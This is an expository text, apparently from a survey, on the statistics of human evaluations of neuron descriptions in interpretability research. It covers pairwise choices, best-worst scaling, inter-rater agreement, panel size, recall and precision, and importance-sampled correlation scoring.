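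A common extension of the model covers choices among several options by making each option's share proportional to exp(θ). With Bai and colleagues' shares, it predicts that workers who saw only Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect would prefer Describe-and-Dissect 69% of the time. The extension assumes that a new option takes votes from the others in proportion to their shares. The example of the reworded method shows that this assumption can be badly wrong, so actual pairwise comparisons would be better evidence.

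Pairwise studies often allow ties and degrees of preference. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) gave participants five options from "Strongly prefer A" to "Strongly prefer B" and randomly reassigned the two methods to the letters for every task, so that a habit of picking A would favour neither. *Command A* also uses five options, but counts strong and slight preferences the same and each tie as half a win:

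win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Using the full five-point scale instead did not change the ranking of the models. A win rate of 50% is ambiguous in the same way as the average of 0.655 in the first CLIP-Dissect study, since every comparison could have been a tie or each side could have won half of them. Reporting the share of ties separately would distinguish the two cases.

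Workers' choices about the same neuron, like their scores, are not independent. If three workers prefer the same description of one neuron, a basic Bradley–Terry model wrongly treats their choices as three independent wins. Resampling whole neurons, with all their choices, gives a more accurate margin of error.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each screen. The rater sees several items, usually four, and picks both the best and the worst. If she picks A as best and D as worst, we know that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C is unknown, so two answers settle five of the six pairs. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives the usual score for an item:

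score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

It ranges from −1 to 1.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compares best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, giving the same total number of annotations for each method, equal to 20 per term. The researchers then repeatedly split the annotations into two random halves, scored the terms from each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The average rank correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations.

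The advantage was largest with five or fewer annotations per term, the range most neuron studies use, and it was also larger for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.17 for ratings and 0.79 for the other method. Ratings may have scored low because it is hard to use a scale consistently. When workers rated the same term twice, they gave a different answer 37% of the time.

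Best-worst scaling would probably help less with neurons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad matched the number of annotations but not the effort, since each best-worst annotation requires two decisions about four items. They also ranked thousands of individual terms, while most neuron studies rank a handful of methods. Averaging a method's ratings over 800 neurons removes much of the noise that makes a single term's score unreliable. Best-worst scaling would help more in finding which neurons a method describes badly, but each screen would then have to show four descriptions with four sets of images. To compare methods, Bai and colleagues could have adopted it by adding one question, asking which of the four descriptions was worst.

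### A winner among bad descriptions

Choices don't show whether any of the options was good, because one description of a neuron wins even if all four are wrong. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to every method's strength θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so four excellent methods could have the same strengths as four useless ones. Best-worst scores have the same limitation. Every screen adds one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of methods that always appear together sum to zero however good their descriptions are.

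Asking for both ratings and choices fills this gap. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* includes a separate study in which participants rated whether a description fit an image fully, partially or not at all. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) had workers rate how well a neuron's concept matched its five most activating texts and, in another task, compare two models' explanations. If a worker called the explanations equally good, the two models had to have the same rating, so the ratings and choices are not independent evidence, as with Bai and colleagues' check. An easier solution is to add a "none of these fits" option or include a carefully written human description among the choices.

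A task with a correct answer also provides an absolute standard. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read an explanation of a feature and decided which of two similar texts activated it. A useless explanation should lead to about 50% correct answers, regardless of how well other methods perform. But each of the three annotators judged only 50 features, and if 40 of 50 answers are correct, the standard error is almost 3 answers. Detecting small differences between methods would require many more features.

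### Means from different papers

A mean of 4.2 in a new paper doesn't show that its method beats Describe-and-Dissect's 4.15. Studies that use numbers from 1 to 5 can differ in almost everything else:

| Study | What a 5 means | Neurons | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Strong agreement that the description is accurate for most of ten images | Random, from four layers | Workers with over 98% approval and 10,000 approved tasks |
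| *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* | Strong agreement that the concept matches five texts | Each model's five most highly activated on each dataset | Workers paid five cents a question |
| *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* | All the concepts in the explanation are aligned, precise or relevant | The first 60 or so by index | 100 participants with over 90% approval and 100 submissions |

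In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), an explanation can contain several concepts, and participants rated how many of them were good, from none to all. A 3 on this scale suggests that some concepts are good and others aren't, while a 3 in Bai and colleagues' study means that the worker neither agreed nor disagreed. Because participants answered different questions in the two studies, rescaling the ratings can't make them comparable.

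Ratings also depend on which neurons, images and workers a study uses. For example, a model's most highly activated neurons may be much easier to describe than random ones.

A method may also change between studies while keeping its name. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested Describe-and-Dissect in 2025, they replaced the language model that summarises its captions, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They expected this not to hurt the results, because an older Llama model had done well in Bai and colleagues' tests. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.120 on their measure, across two networks and two ways of combining the answers, while CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.160. This reverses the order in Bai and colleagues' study, but the question, the images and most of the layers also differed, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

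If both papers rate the same method, such as CLIP-Dissect, with a score of 3.7 in one study and 3.4 in the other, a reader can compare each new method's lead over it instead of the raw means. This corrects for one study's raters being stricter overall, but not for neurons or wording that favour particular methods. A lead of 0.3 is also harder to achieve near the top of the scale.

Having the same people rate old and new descriptions together is much safer than comparing ratings from separate studies, and it is affordable. Bai and colleagues paid workers $192 for 2,400 responses on ResNet-50, or eight cents each. Researchers can make this easy for the next team by publishing their descriptions and the neurons and images they used.

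## Agreement between raters and the problem of small panels

A method's mean rating can be precise and still depend on who gave the ratings, since one person might give the description "stripes" a 4 and another might give it a 2. Reliability is the extent to which other raters would give the same scores. Researchers estimate it by having several people rate the same neurons and measuring how well they agree.

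### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of neurons on which two raters give the same answer. The two evaluators in the first CLIP-Dissect study, who answered yes, maybe or no, agreed on 68.4% of neurons.

Percent agreement is hard to judge alone, because raters also agree by chance. Suppose two people answer yes or no without looking at the images, and each says "yes" 80% of the time. They will both say yes for 64% of neurons and both say no for 4%, so they will agree on 68% even though their answers contain no information about the neurons. Percent agreement can make automated judges look better than they are in the same way. In *C2R* (2026), an AI judge matched people's answers 97.3% of the time, but the scores derived from those answers correlated at only 0.74.

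Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave each answer as often as before but assigned the answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

To get pₑ, one needs to know how often each evaluator gave each answer, which Oikarinen and Weng don't report. So any kappa for their study rests on assumed shares. Suppose both evaluators said yes 50% of the time, maybe 31% and no 19%, which gives the reported mean of 0.655. Then

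pₑ = 0.50² + 0.31² + 0.19² = 0.382

κ = (0.684 − 0.382) / (1 − 0.382) = 0.49

Under these assumptions, the evaluators' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Other shares fit the reported figures too, and if both evaluators used the same shares, kappa could be as low as 0.30 but hardly higher than 0.49. The low value would apply if two thirds of the answers were "maybe", because people who give one answer most of the time often agree by chance. Oikarinen and Weng printed both evaluators' answers for two of the ten layers, so a reader could count the shares there.

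### Near misses and larger panels

Ordinary kappa treats "yes" against "maybe" as just as bad as "yes" against "no". Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

κ_w = 1 − (observed average disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

Linearly weighted kappa measures disagreement as the number of steps between the two answers. The CLIP-Dissect evaluators were one step apart on 29.2% of neurons and two steps apart on 2.4%, an average of 0.34 steps. With the assumed shares, chance would give an average of 0.81 steps, so kappa is 1 − 0.34/0.81, or 0.58. Quadratic weights use the square of the number of steps and give a kappa of 0.67.

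The same answers therefore give a kappa of 0.49, 0.58 or 0.67 depending on the weights, so a kappa means little if the paper doesn't report which weights it used. The weights also raise the problem of unequal steps again, since they assume that "maybe" lies halfway between "yes" and "no".

Other designs need other coefficients:

| Coefficient | Best suited to |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters who both rate every neuron, with unordered answers |
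| Weighted kappa | Two raters who both rate every neuron, with ordered answers |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more ratings per neuron, perhaps from different people, with unordered answers |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps in the data and any type of scale |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings that the researcher plans to average |

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works when each worker rates only some of the neurons. The version for ordinal data would suit most crowd studies that use a five-point scale. Researchers often accept values of 0.667 or higher, as in *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of automated scoring in schools.

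The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between neurons:

ICC = σ²_neuron / (σ²_neuron + σ²_rater + σ²_noise)

The rater term in the intraclass correlation (ICC) accounts for differences in how strictly raters score. If one rater gives three descriptions 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, the ICC is 0.67. Some researchers leave the rater term out, which gives a "consistency" ICC of 1 because the second rater's scores are always one point lower. That version is fine for ranking descriptions when the same people rate all of them, but it overstates agreement when the claim is that descriptions average 4 out of 5.

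An ICC also depends on how much the neurons differ in their ratings. If every description is excellent and raters choose between 4 and 5 more or less at random, they will never be more than a point apart, but the ICC will be close to zero. Adding a few dozen neurons with random words as descriptions would raise the ICC sharply, even if the raters judged the same way as before.

*From Input to Output* measures agreement between its two annotators' five-point ratings with quadratic weights, and also reports how often the ratings were within a point of each other. The annotators also gave each of 40 features one of three relation labels ("Equivalent", "Shift" or "Break"). They agreed on 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.576, which has a margin of error of about 0.2 because there were only 40 features. The agreement rate and kappa together imply a chance agreement of 29%. Two people who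 use three labels in the same proportions agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these annotators must have used the labels in different proportions.

### What an extra rater adds

Averaging over several raters makes a neuron's score more reliable, because their individual errors partly cancel. If ρ is the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of m ratings:

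reliability = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. Six raters are needed to reach 0.8, a common target. Each additional rater raises reliability by less than the one before.

The denominator is the design effect from the comparison of methods, with the same ρ. A high ρ made extra ratings less useful in that comparison, but it helps when estimating how well one neuron's description fits, because a few raters are enough.

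A claim about people in general, such as "people find 80% of these features interpretable", treats the raters as a sample. With two raters, the only evidence of how much people differ is the difference between those two, so a confidence interval that generalises to other raters has one degree of freedom. A 95% interval then extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with about 2 for a large panel. Suppose one evaluator averages 0.70 on the yes/maybe/no scale and the other 0.61. Their mean is 0.655 with a standard error of 0.045, so the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.23, which is past the scale's maximum of 1.

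The table shows how both problems shrink as a panel grows. The last column gives the margin of error for a panel's mean, as a multiple of the standard deviation between raters, when every member rates the same large set of neurons.

| Raters | Reliability of a neuron's average score, if ρ = 0.4 | 95% margin of error for other raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Unknown |
| 2 | 0.57 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
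| 6 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.7 |

### Why more neurons don't help

Small panels often rate hundreds of neurons, and it is tempting to think that 1,000 ratings from two people are as good as 1,000 ratings from a crowd. If R raters each rate the same N neurons, the variance of the mean rating is

σ²_rater / R + σ²_neuron / N + σ²_noise / (RN)

Rating more neurons reduces the error from differences between neurons and from noise, but not the error from differences between raters. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 points for raters' averages, 1 point for neurons' averages, and 0.8 points for noise. With two raters and 50 neurons, the standard error of the mean rating is 0.27. Increasing the number of neurons to 5,000 lowers it only to 0.21, and with two raters, no number of neurons will bring it below that.

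When the same people rate both methods, differences in their strictness cancel out, so the error from having few raters depends on how much they differ in their preference for one method. They can differ a lot. In Zhou, Luo and colleagues' study of pictures that activate DINOv3 features, the four human raters scored EnergyDPS above MACO by 0.13, 0.34, 2.55 and 0.42 points. The average lead is 0.86, but the 95% confidence interval for the average among raters in general runs from −0.94 to 2.66. Rating 10,000 features instead of the study's 100 would hardly have narrowed that interval. All four raters preferred EnergyDPS, which is some evidence for ranking it first, but four people with no real preference would all favor the same method by chance one time in eight.

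*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gives confidence intervals that account only for the sampling of features. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, two authors judged 80% of 30 features interpretable, with an interval from 61% to 92%. Other raters could get a result outside that range. The two authors set a fairly high bar by requiring a clear pattern in all 20 of a feature's top examples as well as in examples with lower activations, and a more lenient pair might have accepted more features. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been overconfident about some features and missed abstract meanings in others. The two raters inspected the features together, so there are no separate ratings from which to calculate agreement.

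Readers also cannot calculate agreement between raters in the Gated SAE study. Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected as many ratings as there were features, 150 for Pythia and 192 for Gemma, so each feature seems to have had a single rater.

Having one person rate each feature is a sensible use of raters' time when features vary a lot. But it leaves the amount of noise in the answers unknown, and noise could have hidden a real difference in this study, which found little. If half of the answers had been random, a real advantage for Gated features would have looked about half as large. Having a second person rate 50 of the features would have given an estimate of kappa to within about 0.2, which is precise enough to distinguish noisy answers from reliable ones.

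A crowd study with three raters per neuron is less vulnerable to unusual raters than a fixed panel of three, since different neurons usually get different workers. How much less depends on how many people took part, which neither Oikarinen and Weng nor Bai and colleagues report. If ten workers did most of the tasks, a crowd study is closer to a panel of ten than to a panel of hundreds.

### Authors and crowd workers

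*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares agreement among authors with agreement among workers. It is the conference version of their study in which raters see 15 images and select the ones that show a concept. The researchers first tested the procedure on ten neurons, using ImageNet class names that they considered fairly unambiguous. The workers' Fleiss's kappa was 0.395. Three of the authors then each rated 150 images for the same ten neurons, and their kappa was 0.774.

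For yes-or-no answers, Fleiss's kappa is almost the same as an intraclass correlation, so these values can be used in the Spearman–Brown formula. By that formula, it takes about five workers to match the reliability of one author. This is practical, since one worker's judgement of one image cost $0.004. In the same tests, however, it was better to spend a small budget on more images with fewer raters each, and a larger budget on more raters per image.

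In the main study, where workers judged real descriptions of hidden neurons, kappa fell to 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for a vision transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to careless answers and partly to ambiguity in the task and bad descriptions. One automatic method, MAIA, sometimes returned the description "Undetermined Selectivity", which is hard to match to photographs.

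Kappa might also fall because fewer images show the concept. Suppose every worker misjudges 13% of images, about the rate that Oikarinen and colleagues estimate. If half of the images show the concept, two workers' kappa will be 0.55. If 10% show it, kappa will be 0.30, and if 5% show it, 0.19. When nearly every correct answer is "no", workers agree by chance more often, so the same errors lower kappa more. Without knowing how common the concepts were, we can't tell how much of the fall from 0.395 to 0.191 reflects worse descriptions.

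Careless answers are probably common on rating scales too. Bai and colleagues' consistency check removed 27% of the responses for ResNet-50. If random clickers pass the check 36% of the time and attentive workers always pass, then about 43% of all responses were random, as were about a fifth of those that passed. The real share could be lower, because attentive workers sometimes fail the check by mistake, or higher, because some careless ways of answering always pass it.

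Authors who act as raters read the instructions carefully because they wrote them, and they know what a feature or an ImageNet class is. But they have also talked to one another about what counts as interpretable, and may all hope that the features will make sense. If two authors both accept a vague pattern as a meaning, they agree but are both wrong. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it counts these shared errors as reliability. A kappa of 0.8 between two authors shows that they apply the same standard, but an outsider may not share it.

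Outsiders can share a bias too. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. If no worker knows what an Alpine ibex is, averaging twenty of them won't rescue a correct description. (Bai and colleagues' instructions did encourage workers to look up words they didn't know.)

A reasonable compromise is to have workers rate every neuron and have two or three experts, preferably from outside the project, rate a random subset. If the experts agree with one another but not with the workers' average, adding more workers won't resolve the disagreement.

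### When "depictions" beats every method

Agreement is even harder to measure when people write descriptions instead of rating them. Bai and colleagues' test, in which the constant answer "depictions" beat every method, shows why. They used 103 neurons of ResNet-152 from MILANNOTATIONS, Hernandez and colleagues' collection of human descriptions. They included only neurons they considered reliable, meaning that at least two of the three human descriptions were similar according to CLIP. They then compared the wordings using three automatic measures of similarity in meaning.

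| Compared with the human descriptions | CLIP | mpnet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| The human descriptions with one another | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

Describe-and-Dissect narrowly beats "depictions" in the last layer on two of the measures, but not on average. Measured with mpnet, "depictions" is twice as close to the human descriptions as those descriptions are to one another.

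The geometry supports Bai and colleagues' explanation that the people who wrote the descriptions disagreed too much. Each of these measures turns a text into a vector (BERTScore uses one for each token), and the vectors of quite different descriptions point in different directions. When pairs of descriptions have an average cosine similarity of 0.12, a text exactly in the middle of many such descriptions would score √0.12, or 0.35. Giving the same answer for every neuron can therefore score 0.25 without describing the neuron.

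However, people can agree about a neuron and still use different words. "Striped fabric" and "parallel lines" may describe the same ten photographs, and a rater who saw either phrase might well choose "agree". The three measures also rank the methods differently, with CLIP-Dissect last of the three methods on CLIP and BERTScore but first on mpnet. The two methods that score highest on mpnet usually give single-word descriptions, so the length of a description may affect its score as much as its meaning does. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that people see different things in the images. One could test this by showing each person's description to the other two and asking them to rate it.

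### Repeating a whole study

An agreement coefficient measures agreement among raters who saw the same screens and instructions. A second team would make its own choices about recruitment, layout and exclusions. Such choices may have helped to move Describe-and-Dissect's average by 0.2 points, even within one group of researchers.

Researchers who study computer-generated text have more experience with repeating human evaluations, and their results are discouraging. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz et al., 2023) reviewed five years of papers and estimated that other researchers could repeat only about 5% of the human evaluations from public information, or about 20% with help from the original authors. Repeated evaluations often produced different scores and sometimes didn't support the original conclusions.

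The larger neuron studies would be easier to repeat than most, because Oikarinen & Weng and Bai et al. both report the screen that workers saw, the pay, the entry requirements and the rule for choosing images. An expert panel is harder to reproduce because part of the procedure depends on judgments the experts haven't written down. A second team could use Anthropic's 14-point rubric and still not know how much confidence in an interpretation is worth 2 points instead of 3.

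### Disagreement about ambiguous neurons

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that it is often a mistake to treat disagreement as error, as this section has so far, because annotators may disagree when the material itself is ambiguous, and forcing them to agree discards information about that ambiguity.

Raters can disagree about a polysemantic neuron without any of them making a mistake. Suppose a neuron's top images are five dog faces and five cupcakes, and the description is "dog faces". One rater chooses "disagree" because five out of ten isn't most, while another chooses "agree" because the description gets half of the neuron exactly right. If four raters answer 5, 5, 1 and 1, the mean is 3, the same as for a description that all four find mediocre, and only the spread distinguishes the two cases. Stricter instructions, such as defining "agree" as seven or more images,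 could make the raters agree, but the higher kappa would then partly reflect the instructions.

If raters disagree because of the neurons themselves and not because of inattention, the neurons that divide one panel should also divide a second. Three ratings per neuron are too few for this test, because the spread of three numbers is very noisy. Another test is to have the same people rate the same neurons again a week later. Someone who changes their own answer is adding noise, while two people who each repeat different answers really disagree. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study of positive and negative words, people changed their answers 37% of the time, so a good part of the disagreement on rating scales is probably noise.

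In *Beyond Top Activations*, the authors agreed with each other far more than the workers did about the same ten neurons, which also suggests that much of the workers' disagreement is error. But the concepts for those neurons were class names that the researchers had picked for being unambiguous. Hidden neurons could be different, and no one has published a comparable author panel for them. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest letting raters mark a case as indeterminate, which would separate "I can't tell whether this image shows the concept" from a careless "no". On a five-point scale, this option would have to be a separate button, since raters may already be using "neither agree nor disagree" for both uncertain and careless answers.

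## What a rating of top-activating inputs measures

Raters can agree perfectly and still give a bad description full marks. Their agreement makes the score reliable, but the score is valid only if it reflects how well the description captures the neuron's behaviour, which is what researchers take it to measure.

Suppose a neuron activates only on dogs, and a collection of 10,000 photographs includes 1,000 of dogs and 3,000 of other animals. The neuron's ten top-activating images all show dogs. A rater who sees them with the description "animal" has good reason to choose "strongly agree", because the word describes all ten. But someone who used the description to predict the neuron's activations would wrongly expect it to activate on the 3,000 photographs of other animals too.

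A description that is too narrow can also get full marks. If a neuron responds to many kinds of dogs but most strongly to poodles, its top ten images may all be poodles. "Poodle" then describes every image the rater sees, although it misses most of the dogs that activate the neuron.

### Recall and precision

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues put this objection in mathematical form by treating a description as a prediction of when the neuron is active. For image i, let aᵢ be 1 if the activation is high and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be 1 if the description fits the image and 0 otherwise. Then

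recall = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

precision = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ

Recall is the share of activating images that the description fits. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. Raters who see only top-activating images can provide information about recall but not precision, because precision depends on images they did not see.

The table shows the results for the dog neuron, assuming that 100 of the 1,000 dogs are poodles and that the neuron is equally active on all dogs except poodles, for which it is slightly more active.

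| Description | Recall, top ten images | Recall, all activating images | Precision | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| "poodle" | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 |

All three descriptions look perfect on the top ten images. (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues called their 2014 score "precision", but it is recall in this terminology, because it was the percentage of a neuron's top images that fit the name.)

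A five-point rating only roughly measures recall, and some raters will mark "animal" down because "dog" is clearly better. The two evaluators in the first CLIP-Dissect study were instructed to mark down generic descriptions in this way. But they had to guess how broad the neuron was, because a neuron that responds to all animals could also have ten dogs as its top inputs, and "animal" would then be the right description.

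Anthropic's evaluator scored passages from across a feature's activation range. This should expose a description that is too narrow, such as "poodle" for a feature that responds to dogs in general. It would not expose one that is too broad, such as "animal", because nearly every passage he saw activated the feature at least weakly.

### Two sanity checks for metrics

Recall is one of 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues compare. They propose two simple tests for these metrics, based on the idea that the correct description of a neuron should score higher than one that is too narrow or too broad.

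The Missing Labels Test simulates a description that is too narrow. It takes the correct labels, which mark every image that shows the concept, and deletes each one with probability one half. The Extra Labels Test simulates a description that is too broad by also labelling images that don't show the concept. A good metric should give a clearly lower score in both cases.

A neuron that is fully active on 100 of 10,000 images and inactive on the rest can illustrate how metrics fail. The correct description fits exactly those 100 images. A description that is too narrow fits 50 of them, and one that is too broad fits all 100 plus 100 others.

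| Metric | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy: share of images predicted correctly | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| AUC: chance of telling an activating image from an inactive one | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Mean activation difference: average activation with the concept minus average without it | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| IoU: images with both concept and activation, divided by images with either | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
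| F1: harmonic mean of recall and precision | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first five metrics change little or not at all for one of the two bad descriptions. Accuracy is the worst because almost any description correctly classifies most of the 9,900 inactive images. AUC has a similar weakness for broad descriptions, since 100 false matches are only about 1% of the inactive images.

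Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests in both vision and language models, on hidden neurons, output neurons and linear probes (directions trained to detect a known concept). Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The researchers consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

Even a good metric can fail because of how researchers select inputs. Bills and colleagues scored descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons by correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. In the example above, a sample of 20 random inactive images has an 82% chance of containing none of the broad description's 100 false matches. If it contains none, the broad description scores as well as the correct one. Correlation passes the tests when computed over the whole dataset but fails them with this kind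 of sampling.

### Labelling images from the whole range

*Beyond Top Activations* puts the recommendation into practice with human raters. Workers select the images that show the concept, and Oikarinen and colleagues combine their answers into a label cᵢ for each image and calculate

correlation = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐσ_c)

over all N images. Here aᵢ is the neuron's actual activation instead of a 0 or 1, the bars mark averages, and the σs are standard deviations. The workers never see the activations and don't have to judge whether the description is good. They only say what is in the photographs, and the calculation shows whether the neuron follows it.

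Cost is an obstacle to labelling all 50,000 images. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate it at around $600 per description, or about $1 million for a few thousand neurons.

Worker errors are also an obstacle because most concepts are rare. Compared with ImageNet's own labels, workers were wrong about 23% of the time. If a worker with that error rate labels 10,000 images, 100 of which show the concept, she correctly selects 77 and wrongly selects 2,277. Only about 3% of the images she selects show the concept. Even if a neuron is active on exactly the 100 images that show the concept, its correlation with her labels will be about 0.13 instead of 1.

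(A draft from June 2025 put the error rate at 13%, which would give 87 correct selections and 1,287 false ones. The draft's scores for the methods were also somewhat higher than those in the final version.)

A majority vote among three workers reduces the error rate from 23% to about 13%. This still leaves more than 1,300 false matches, and the correlation for a perfect description rises only to 0.21.

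### Choosing which images to show

If a concept appears in 1% of images, a random sample of 180 will contain fewer than two examples on average, and one sample in six will contain none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, showing informative images more often and then correcting for the oversampling.

The most informative images are those that contribute most to the correlation. The ideal probability of choosing an image is proportional to the absolute value of the product of its standardised activation and standardised label. Nobody knows the labels in advance, so the researchers use estimates from SigLIP, a newer model than CLIP that also matches text with images. They draw 80% of the sample according to these estimates and 20% at random.

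If an image is 20 times as likely to appear as it would be in a random sample, the correction gives it one twentieth of the usual weight. The random 20% guarantees every image at least a fifth of its ordinary chance of appearing, so no weight can exceed 5. Without the random 20%, an image that SigLIP wrongly scored low could appear by chance with a weight large enough to dominate the result.

Wrong predictions from SigLIP make the estimate noisier, but the correction keeps them from biasing it. How much the method helps depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a test on 2,048 neurons, with 180 images per estimate, the method cut the average relative error from 68% to 9% for the neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, which were about half of the total. For concepts on which SigLIP performed close to chance, the error hardly changed, from 27.1% to 26.8%.

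### Combining the votes

A simple majority treats "yes" as equally convincing for common and rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the concept is to be present, given the votes, the workers' error rate and a prior probability. In odds form, it is

odds after the votes = odds before × (0.77 / 0.23)^(yes votes − no votes)

Each net "yes" multiplies the odds by about 3.3. With a prior probability of 0.05, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the votes of three workers lead to the following labels:

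| Yes votes out of three | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.66 |

Two votes out of three leave the concept improbable here, although majority rule would accept it. The probability is sensitive to the error rate. At the draft's 13%, it would be 0.26 with two votes and 0.94 with three.

Using these probabilities as labels raises the correlation for a perfect description of a 1% concept from 0.21 to about 0.35. For a concept that appears in 10% of images, the correlation is 0.64. Workers' mistakes therefore lower the scores of rare concepts much more than those of common ones, even after aggregation. A score of 0.1 is still low, but the practical maximum for a rare concept is closer to 0.35 than to 1.

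The researchers also tried using SigLIP to estimate a separate prior probability for each image that the concept is present. If the prior is 0.5, two votes out of three raise the probability to 0.77. If the prior is 0.001, the same votes raise it only to 0.003, so a low SigLIP estimate can outweigh the votes of two of the three people.

This use of Bayes' rule assumes that workers make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every image. That can't be quite right, because with an independent error rate of 23%, Fleiss's kappa could not exceed 0.29, and the workers' kappa in the validation study was 0.395. The workers must have tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because some photographs are ambiguous or have the wrong ImageNet label. Three votes for "yes" are weaker evidence if the image misleads most people. The researchers tested a model in which error rates varied between images,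 but it did slightly worse than the simpler one.

### What the savings amount to

Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that importance sampling cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and Bayesian aggregation cuts the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together, the two methods reduce costs about 40-fold. A study of 1,000 descriptions cost $2,160 instead of around $90,000. That is $2.16 per description, with 180 images each rated by three workers.

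They checked the combination on ten ResNet-50 neurons, using ImageNet class names as descriptions and collecting nine answers for each of 600 images per neuron. At the main study's budget, the estimated correlation was off by about 25% on average when every image had the same prior, and by about 20% with SigLIP's priors. These errors are too large to closely compare two descriptions of one neuron, but averaging over 100 neurons removes much of the error.

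The validation may overstate SigLIP's accuracy, because it uses short class names, the kind of text SigLIP handles best. SigLIP might be less accurate for a long phrase about lighting or texture.

### Which methods won

The main study covered 100 neurons from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 from the last layer of a vision transformer, ViT-B-16. An automated test had already eliminated the weaker methods, including Network Dissection and MILAN. Of the five methods left, Linear Explanations, INVERT and MAIA did not appear in the 1-to-5 ratings. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, but in this study it could use only one concept per neuron. INVERT chooses a concept from labelled data according to its AUC. MAIA uses a language model that runs its own experiments on the neuron.

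The table shows average correlations, with standard errors over neurons. Under "Votes", every image had the same prior of 0.05, so the labels depended only on what workers selected.

| Method | ResNet-50, votes | ResNet-50, SigLIP priors | ViT-B-16, votes | ViT-B-16, SigLIP priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.102 ± 0.012 | 0.245 ± 0.021 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.093 ± 0.014 | 0.157 ± 0.017 |
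| INVERT | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.147 ± 0.005 | 0.064 ± 0.014 | 0.117 ± 0.020 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.013 | 0.090 ± 0.015 |
| MAIA | 0.088 ± 0.010 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.126 ± 0.017 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that it did best because it is the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations instead of only the highest ones. Their suggestion makes sense because the measure also covers the whole range.

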